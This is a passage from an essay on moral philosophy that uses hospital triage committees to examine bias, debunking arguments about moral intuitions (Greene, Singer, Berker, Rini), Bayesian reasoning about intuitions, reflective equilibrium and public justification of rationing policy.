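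Many people in these studies would probably have given the same answer in either order, but we can't tell which ones. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts until they agree, because some of the verdicts may depend on which case a philosopher happened to consider first. A triage committee can deal with the problem more easily. If half the members read the files in one order and half in the other, their votes will show any difference between the two halves.

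### Removing the occasion for bias

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how a choice is set up may work better than training the people who make it. A committee can hide facts about the patients, fix its criteria in advance, or draw lots between patients with similar claims. These measures can work even if the members never learn what would have influenced them. The argument for them is based mostly on what the earlier experiments and records show about how bias enters these decisions.

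Hiding a patient's identity can keep a committee from being influenced by facts that shouldn't affect its decision. A member who never learns whether the patient is called Chip or Tyrone can't change his principles to suit the name. But other details can reveal the same facts. Members of the Seattle committee asked not to know the patients' names, but still heard about each candidate's job, church and children. Some facts can't be hidden because the decision depends on them. Age, for instance, helps a doctor predict survival even if it should count for nothing else. One doctor could estimate the odds and pass only that number to the committee. This would keep the photograph and the smoking history from the people who vote, but it wouldn't correct for a doctor who underestimated a smoker's chances out of disapproval. A hospital could measure how much the method helps by giving some committees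 the full files and others the edited ones, and comparing their choices.

Fixing the criteria in advance stops people from picking a principle after seeing who would gain from it. In Hodson's college admissions experiment, prejudiced participants gave more weight to whichever qualification the Black applicant lacked. They could not have done this if they had settled the weights before opening the files. Likewise, if the triage committee has agreed that survival comes first and waiting time breaks ties, a member who favours the 34-year-old can't cite her children instead when her odds of survival are poor.

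Setting fixed criteria only moves the judgement to an earlier stage, where it can do more damage. The six-month sobriety rule was a fixed criterion, and it denied livers to patients with severe hepatitis, for whom it was never suitable. A precise rule can also favour the people who write it. Older doctors drafting a policy on age know their own ages, even if they don't know who next year's patients will be. The veil of ignorance may be more useful to them while they draft the policy than to a doctor choosing between two patients.

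A lottery removes the choice altogether, but the more the patients' claims differ, the greater the loss. Suppose one patient has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with treatment and the other 45 per cent. Over 100 such pairs, always treating the first would save 50 people on average, and drawing lots would save 47.5. If the chances were 80 and 20 per cent, the averages would be 80 and 50. People seem to take this into account. They rate lotteries as very unfair in general, but many chose a coin toss between patients with equal chances of survival or nearly equal ages.

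The hospital also has to decide beforehand how closely matched two patients must be before it draws lots. Gradwohl's participants could leave any choice to chance, but they often picked a patient themselves. A committee that may draw lots whenever it likes will probably do so when it has no favourite.

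## Whether the evidence gives reason to distrust the intuitions

Hiding a patient's photograph or fixing the criteria in advance is worth the trouble only if the intuitions it shuts out deserve distrust. The evidence might support any of three conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- Misreported reasons: the reason a person gave did not cause the verdict.
- Unreliable verdicts: the person's verdicts are a poor guide to who ought to get the treatment.
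- Unsupported principles: a principle has nothing in its favour if people accept it only because it fits such verdicts.

### False reasons and bad verdicts

Whether people report their reasons accurately doesn't determine whether their verdicts are reliable. Suppose Carol always votes for the younger patient and always says, sincerely, that she does so because the younger patient is more likely to survive. If hospitals ought to treat the youngest first, her verdicts are always right even though she is always wrong about her reasons. Suppose David always votes for the White patient and reports his reasons accurately. His verdicts are still appalling.

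Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), imagines a friend called Alice who goes on many dates and explains afterwards what she thought of each person, calling one brilliant and another self-absorbed. After scores of dates, she has liked everyone taller than six foot four and nobody shorter. Greene concludes that her talk of wit and kindness is rationalisation. He points out that we can discover this without examining her explanations, just by finding a factor that predicts her verdicts and has no plausible link to the reasons she gives. Few of us would then trust her opinion on whether a man is witty, but her verdicts may still be an excellent guide to whom she would enjoy seeing again.

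A false reason still misleads the people who rely on it. If the committee voted for the 34-year-old because one member said she was more likely to survive, but her odds had nothing to do with his choice, then the others relied on support that his judgement never had, and they are left with only the judgement itself.

To conclude from this that a verdict is unreliable, we must also assume that its real cause has no bearing on who should be treated. People sometimes accept this premise themselves. In the changed-name studies, nearly everyone said that a victim's race should make no difference. If race did affect their answers, they judged wrongly by their own standards.

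### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses support because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. Suppose you believe a ward has 12 patients because you read it on a board, and then learn that a child wrote the number for fun. There may still be 12 patients, but you no longer have any reason to think so. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman lists disputes about colour, mathematics, religion and time among those in which philosophers use such arguments.

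The best-known moral version comes from Peter Singer, a utilitarian, who holds that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, took up Greene's early brain-imaging work on the trolley cases. With the steps separated, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but right to throw the switch, because the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
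2. They respond this way because, for most of human evolution, people could only hurt one another at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
4. So the difference between the two responses is no evidence of a moral difference between the two acts.
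5. So a principle gains no support from fitting both responses.

The argument so far doesn't establish that anyone should push the man. One could just as consistently conclude that throwing the switch is also wrong. Singer reaches his conclusion by adding a separate moral claim, that one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

Some philosophers defend complicated theories of rights on which one may throw the switch but not push the man. Others defend theories of duty on which one must save a child drowning nearby but need not save starving children overseas. These theories match what people feel anyway, and Greene thinks the feelings came first and the theories rationalise them. He thinks the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does no good is also a rationalisation. The urge to punish probably evolved because it kept people cooperating, and we would have it whether or not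 anyone deserved to suffer.

The match is less of a coincidence if the philosophers built their theories to fit intuitions about cases, but then they can't also cite it as independent proof that the intuitions are correct. According to *On Greene's Neuroscientific Challenge To Deontological Ethics*, deontologists can also distinguish "practical" intuitions from "theoretical" ones and argue that Greene's evidence undermines only the practical kind. If that is right, a principle about respecting persons might withstand Greene's challenge even if the verdict on the footbridge case did not.

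Peter Unger had already made a similar argument about rescue in his book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, a driver finds a man with a badly injured leg at the roadside and leaves him there because the blood would ruin the car's leather seats. The man loses the leg. In another, someone throws away a charity's letter, knowing that a $100 gift would save more than thirty children. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the letter, although far more was at stake with the letter. Unger attributed the difference to things that don't matter morally, such as how conspicuous the need is, and concluded that ignoring the letter is seriously wrong.

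His argument has the same gap as Singer's. If conspicuousness doesn't matter, people ought to judge the two cases more similarly, but they could do that by becoming more lenient towards the driver. Greene's explanation of why nearby victims move us more also relies partly on the identifiable victim effect, which a preregistered study has since failed to replicate.

In 2014 Greene offered an argument that doesn't depend on any single irrelevant factor. He wrote that automatic responses get their information from genes, culture and personal experience. If none of these has prepared us for a new kind of problem, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to handle it well, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning. Dale, in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what counts as an unfamiliar problem. Triage shows why this is hard to answer. An intensive-care doctor may have put thousands of patients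 on ventilators but never had to choose between two of them. Whether the problem is familiar to her depends on whether her experience has taught her what this choice requires, which is what we were trying to find out.

### Replies to the argument

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, starts by rejecting three weaker arguments for dismissing deontological intuitions, which he thinks make the main argument more appealing. The first is that these intuitions are emotional, but emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. The second is that they are mental shortcuts, which are often wrong. But we can call a shortcut unreliable only if we already know the right answers, and in ethics people disagree about those. The third is that they are products of evolution, but consequentialist intuitions, and our capacity for mathematics and science, presumably evolved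 as well.

The remaining claim is that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, namely how close and personal the harm is. Berker doubts that they respond to this. In his variant of a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a wheeled platform in the trolley's path. You can push the platform clear, but it will roll down a hill and crush a bystander. The harm is violent and direct, yet Berker expects most people to accept pushing the platform. Greene conceded that his original way of sorting the cases didn't work. Berker adds that once someone finds the feature that does separate the footbridge case from the switch case, it may not seem morally irrelevant.

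Even if it does, deontologists can likewise object that consequentialist intuitions ignore something important, such as the difference between one person's loss and another's gain. The two sides are then back to arguing about which features matter, as they were before the brain-imaging studies. Berker concludes that the argument depends entirely on its moral premise. He says it is just as plausible without the word "emotional".

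He is right about the brain scans. But the argument also needs a factual premise about what people's judgements respond to. The experiments with paired stories provide evidence for this premise, and they showed that people often can't identify what they are responding to by introspection. The moral premise still needs to be defended.

How much this matters depends on how disputed the moral premise is. A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree that a victim's name should not decide whether he lives. They will find it harder to agree on whether physical force should matter, and they may well disagree about age.

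Another worry is that the argument would discredit too many moral beliefs. Guy Kahane discusses this in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), which describes a version by Richard Joyce aimed at all moral beliefs. Darwin had remarked that if people had evolved to live like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce argues that scientists can explain how we came by our moral sense without assuming that anything really is right or wrong. If that discredits the belief that pushing the man is wrong, it seems to discredit the belief that five deaths are worse than one too.

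Singer tries to exempt the second belief, that everyone's good counts equally. He argues that evolution gave us concern for relatives and allies but no general love of humanity, so this belief probably isn't an evolved response. He suggests that it is a rational intuition, closer to an axiom. Berker finds this hard to believe, and says it is a false choice to divide moral judgements into those that come from evolution and culture and those that have a rational basis, since a judgement could belong to both groups. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) compares ethics with mathematics, where a purely causal account of competent people's beliefs would leave something out. The same may be true of ethics, if there are ethical truths and people sometimes recognise them, but the comparison can't show that they do.

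An argument against all moral belief is of little use to a triage committee with one ventilator, because it would equally weaken the case for choosing the younger patient, choosing the sicker patient and holding a lottery. Only an argument that discredits some intuitions but not others could change what the committee does.

Regina Rini (2016) argued in *Debunking debunking* that selective arguments lead to a regress. To dismiss a judgement because of its psychological origins, a philosopher has to judge that those origins have nothing to do with moral truth. This second judgement is partly moral and has its own psychological origins, which the philosopher can check only by making another moral judgement, and so on without end. Berker had raised a similar possibility in a footnote, asking whether researchers should next scan people deciding which factors matter, and then scan whoever assesses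 those scans.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks we may rely on a moral judgement only after checking where it came from, but less serious for someone who relies on a judgement until there is a particular reason to doubt it. Nobody has found such a reason to doubt that a patient's name is irrelevant, so the committee can rely on that judgement without checking further. However, deontologists may likewise keep the footbridge verdict until someone shows what is wrong with it.

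### Intuitions as evidence

An intuition may make its verdict somewhat more likely to be right without proving it, a possibility the debate so far can seem to overlook. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Before she has any intuition, a committee member thinks there is an even chance that the woman should get the ventilator. Then she reads the files and feels strongly that the woman should. Suppose she would have this intuition in 80 per cent of the cases where it was right and 30 per cent of those where it was wrong. The rule for updating is:

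odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the intuition if right ÷ chance of the intuition if wrong)

The odds were 1 to 1, so they become 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.67 to 1. That is a probability of 2.67 ÷ 3.67, or 73 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the files contain an appealing photograph, which triggers the intuition 80 per cent of the time whether or not the intuition is right. She doesn't know whether this file has one. If the woman should not get the ventilator, the chance that the intuition occurs is now the average of 30 and 80 per cent, which is 55 per cent. The odds that the woman should get it rise only to 0.80 ÷ 0.55, or 1.45 to 1.

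| What she knows about the photograph | Chance of the intuition if right | Chance of the intuition if wrong | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has none | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Half of all files have one | 80% | 55% | 59% |
| The file has one | 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row the intuition is worthless as evidence, but the verdict is no less likely to be right than it was before she had the intuition. Debunking takes away a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite. The table also suggests that hiding the photographs could help, even though the committee learns nothing new, because it moves the committee from the second row to the first.

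Agreement doesn't solve the problem if everyone sees the same photograph. Suppose ten members read the file separately and all favour the woman. If no files had photographs, the probability that they are right would rise above 99.9 per cent. If half of all files have a photograph, it rises only to about 67 per cent, and adding more members would not raise it further, because the photograph could have swayed them all. A survey of millions of people has the same weakness if they share a bias.

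These sums assume there is a right answer. Readers who doubt this can take "right" to mean whatever the person would conclude with full information and plenty of time to think. Either way, nobody can measure the 80 and the 30, because nobody has an independent list of correct verdicts to check intuitions against. Researchers can measure how often an irrelevant cue changes people's answers. From this we can learn that the intuition deserves less weight than we gave it, but not how much it deserved to start with.

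### Intuition as a learned skill

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks moral intuitions can deserve a good deal of trust because they can draw on long experience. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) recounts his example of a defence lawyer in a murder trial. The evidence is on her side, yet she senses that she is losing the jury. She can't at first say what is wrong, but her feeling draws on years in courtrooms. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) describes learning systems that use experience to build a model of the world, including what people are like and what helps or harms them. On this account, we need no special moral faculty, because the same general processes that teach a child how objects behave also teach her how people behave.

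To support this, Railton used informal polls of students about new trolley cases. In one, five workers stand in the trolley's path. If you wave them off the track, they will escape, but another man will see you wave, step onto the track and die. In the other, you can beckon to a large man, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Neither case involves force, one person dies in both, and the gestures are much alike. Greene's theory therefore seems to predict similar answers, but Railton's students accepted waving and rejected beckoning. He also asked whether they would still trust a roommate who had made each gesture. If the roommate had beckoned, 79 per cent would trust him less, while if he had waved, 68 per cent would trust him the same. Railton concluded that people were responding to what the act suggested about the person who did it.

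But the two cases also differ in that the large man's death is a means of saving the five, because his body stops the trolley, while the death of the man who sees the wave is a side effect. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) present this difference as a possible limitation of Railton's work in *To beckon or not to beckon*. Their preregistered pilot study found a confound that had probably influenced his results. They then ran a larger replication with more varied participants and better controls, and found that judgements depended both on personal force and on whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

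So the students' answers no longer give much support to Railton's explanation in particular, though intuitions could still be learned. The replication doesn't show that intuitions are unreliable either, because many philosophers think it really is worse to use someone as a means. Whether the result counts for or against intuition depends on a moral premise, much as Berker said.

Greene used to suggest that we have an innate alarm against personal violence, but he now thinks that learning plays the larger part. He argues, however, that learning produces good intuitions only if the cases people learn from resemble the ones they will face and the feedback they get matches what they really value.

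Greene illustrates the danger with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Researchers feed a rat until it wants no more and put it straight back in the apparatus, and in some conditions it goes on pressing. It has learned to feel good about pressing levers, and the feeling doesn't depend on any idea of what the lever is for. People can also work out what an act will lead to, but Greene thinks many moral feelings attach to the act itself, as the rat's does. A doctor's reluctance to take a patient off a ventilator might be an example. She would have learned it on wards where removing the machine harmed that patient and helped nobody else. In a shortage, removing it may save another patient, but her reluctance will feel the same.

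Greene and Railton disagree less than their examples suggest. Railton concedes that intuitions will be biased if the experience behind them was biased, and Greene says their difference is one of emphasis. The important question for triage is what sort of feedback people get. Someone who lets down a friend usually finds out how the friend feels about it, but a committee that works from files may never meet the family of the patient it turned away.

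Joshua May defends moral judgement differently in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that debunkers face a dilemma, because the influences on moral judgement that are clearly irrelevant tend to be small, while the large ones are not clearly irrelevant. Disgust is an example of a small influence. Greene cites a study in which people sitting at a filthy desk judged acts more harshly, but only if they were very aware of their bodily states. A later meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin found that such incidental disgust had an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and perhaps none after allowing for unpublished results.

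Much of the evidence on rescue fits May's dilemma. Age has a large effect on whom people save, but many would defend it as a reason. Hardly anyone would defend choosing by the victim's name, but the evidence that names matter is modest and needs replicating. The dilemma fails, however, for the wording of questions, which has a large effect even though almost nobody would call it a moral reason. Philosophers became far more willing to gamble when researchers described the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. This is reason to distrust intuitions about risky rescues, at least, and a committee should read its options in both wordings before it votes.

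### What invented reasons are good for

Defenders of intuition can accept that people invent reasons and still think those reasons are useful. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman points out that habit, instinct and social norms guide behaviour alongside reasoning. They may contain useful information that the person has never put into words, and an invented reason can put some of it into a form the person can reason with. Cushman calls this a useful fiction.

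A nurse might always check the quietest patient first without ever having thought about why. When a student asks, she says that very sick people often stop complaining. Her habit grew out of years in which quiet patients turned out to be in trouble, and this reason played no part in forming it. By the definition used here, she is rationalising. But what she says may be true, and now that she has put it into words, she can teach it, apply it to a new ward and notice where it doesn't hold.

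The method is reliable only if the habit behind it is sound. If her habit had come from disliking patients who complain, she could have given the same explanation just as sincerely, and the student would have learned a prejudice presented as clinical advice. Members of the Seattle dialysis committee may have done something similar when they explained that churchgoers would stick to the treatment. It is best to treat an invented reason as a hypothesis. A hospital can check whether quiet patients are sicker or whether churchgoers keep to their diets, but it cannot check in the same way whether a father of six deserves a place more than a bachelor does.

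### Adjusting principles and verdicts together

Rawls hoped that reflective equilibrium could make a set of intuitions secure even if no single one is. You start with your considered judgements about cases, leaving out any you made in haste or fear or with something to gain, and look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you give up whichever seems less certain.

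A committee might start with the principle that the patient with the best chance of survival goes first. It then faces a case in which the principle favours a man of 80 over a woman of 30 because his chance of survival is one percentage point higher. The members could keep the principle despite their discomfort, or they could amend it so that small differences in the chance of survival don't count. If they amend it, they have to check what the new version implies for the cases they have already decided.

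Singer objects that the method treats intuitions like scientific data. Scientists can't simply discard observations, because their theories are meant to explain them. But Singer sees no reason why a moral theory, which is meant to guide our actions, has to explain what we already think. Our opinions on suicide or abortion may only reflect nearly two thousand years of Christian teaching, and people raised elsewhere could reach a different equilibrium. The Moral Machine data give his point some support, since the preference for saving the young varied considerably between countries.

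Norman Daniels defended a wider version of the method, in which people also weigh background theories and evidence, including evidence about where their intuitions come from. In a reply to Singer that Berker summarises, Folke Tersman argued that people using this wider method could take account of any experiments that showed some intuitions to be unreliable. Singer accepts this but thinks it makes the method nearly empty, because the method then allows any way of doing ethics, even one that rejects every ordinary moral belief.

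That seems too harsh. The wide method requires people to say which judgement they are giving up and why, even though it doesn't settle which theory to accept. A committee that learned that its members favoured patients whose files included a photograph would have to check whether its principles still had any support without those votes. The order effects among philosophers suggest a more serious difficulty, which is that two careful committees could begin with different files and reach perfect equilibrium on different rules.

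### Why policy demands more than private choice

A woman who gives her savings to one sick child because his face moved her doesn't owe other sick children an explanation. But a hospital that gives him the only ventilator owes the other patients one, because it is using public resources, the patients can't go elsewhere, and those it refuses may die.

People affected by these decisions need a reason that they could assess for themselves. Railton thinks moral and scientific inquiry should both be impartial, general and consistent, and that neither should appeal to special authority. An official who says "it just seemed right" is appealing to special authority, because nobody else can examine how it seemed to her. Rawls similarly thought that citizens should justify basic laws to one another in terms that people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. Daniels and the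 psychiatrist James Sabin applied this idea to health care, proposing that whoever sets limits on treatment should publish the decision and its grounds, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals, and make sure that these conditions are met.

A demand for public reasons may lead officials to invent them, and the people affected usually can't tell. But publishing a reason makes its origin less important. Suppose a hospital announces that it chose a woman because she was more likely to survive, when it really chose her because she had children. The families of later patients can hold the hospital to the reason it gave. If the next case is a childless man with better odds than a young mother, the hospital must either choose him or explain what has changed. A private person who rationalises isn't held to her earlier reasons in this way, because nobody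 keeps a record of them.

Consistency also matters more in an institution. People in the kidney study sometimes changed their answers about the same difficult pair of patients. That is tolerable when someone is deciding how to spend her own money, but in a hospital it means that two patients with identical claims can get different treatment because they fell ill on different days.

A flawed rule can also affect far more patients than one doctor's flawed intuition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an irrelevant feature changes two choices in every hundred. A doctor who makes 50 such choices in her career will get about one wrong for that reason, while a national rule with the same flaw, applied to 50,000 patients, will get 1,000 wrong. Doctors also have different biases, which may partly cancel out across a country, whereas a flawed rule harms the same kind of patient every time.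 But anyone can read a rule and object to it. Opponents of the six-month sobriety requirement could compare it with survival figures, which would have been much harder if each surgeon had relied on intuition about drinkers.

Greene gives another reason for caution, especially on public questions. He thinks moral intuitions are fairly good at helping people get along within a group, because people get plenty of practice at this in everyday life. Intuitions work less well when groups with different values disagree, because the members of each group have been brought up to find their own answer obvious. Disputes about rationing are often of this kind. For example, Swiss lay people and general practitioners preferred different principles for allocating organs, and neither group can settle the disagreement by reporting how strongly it feels.

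An official can still treat an intuition as a reason to re-examine a decision. Oregon's commissioners were right to be alarmed when their formula ranked a tooth cap above surgery for ectopic pregnancy. But they couldn't tell from their alarm whether the cost figures were wrong or the formula had left out something important, and it would have been a poor answer to a patient whose treatment fell below the cut-off. The principle that preventing death comes before relieving minor discomfort would have been a better answer, because the patient could have asked whether the commission had applied it to her.
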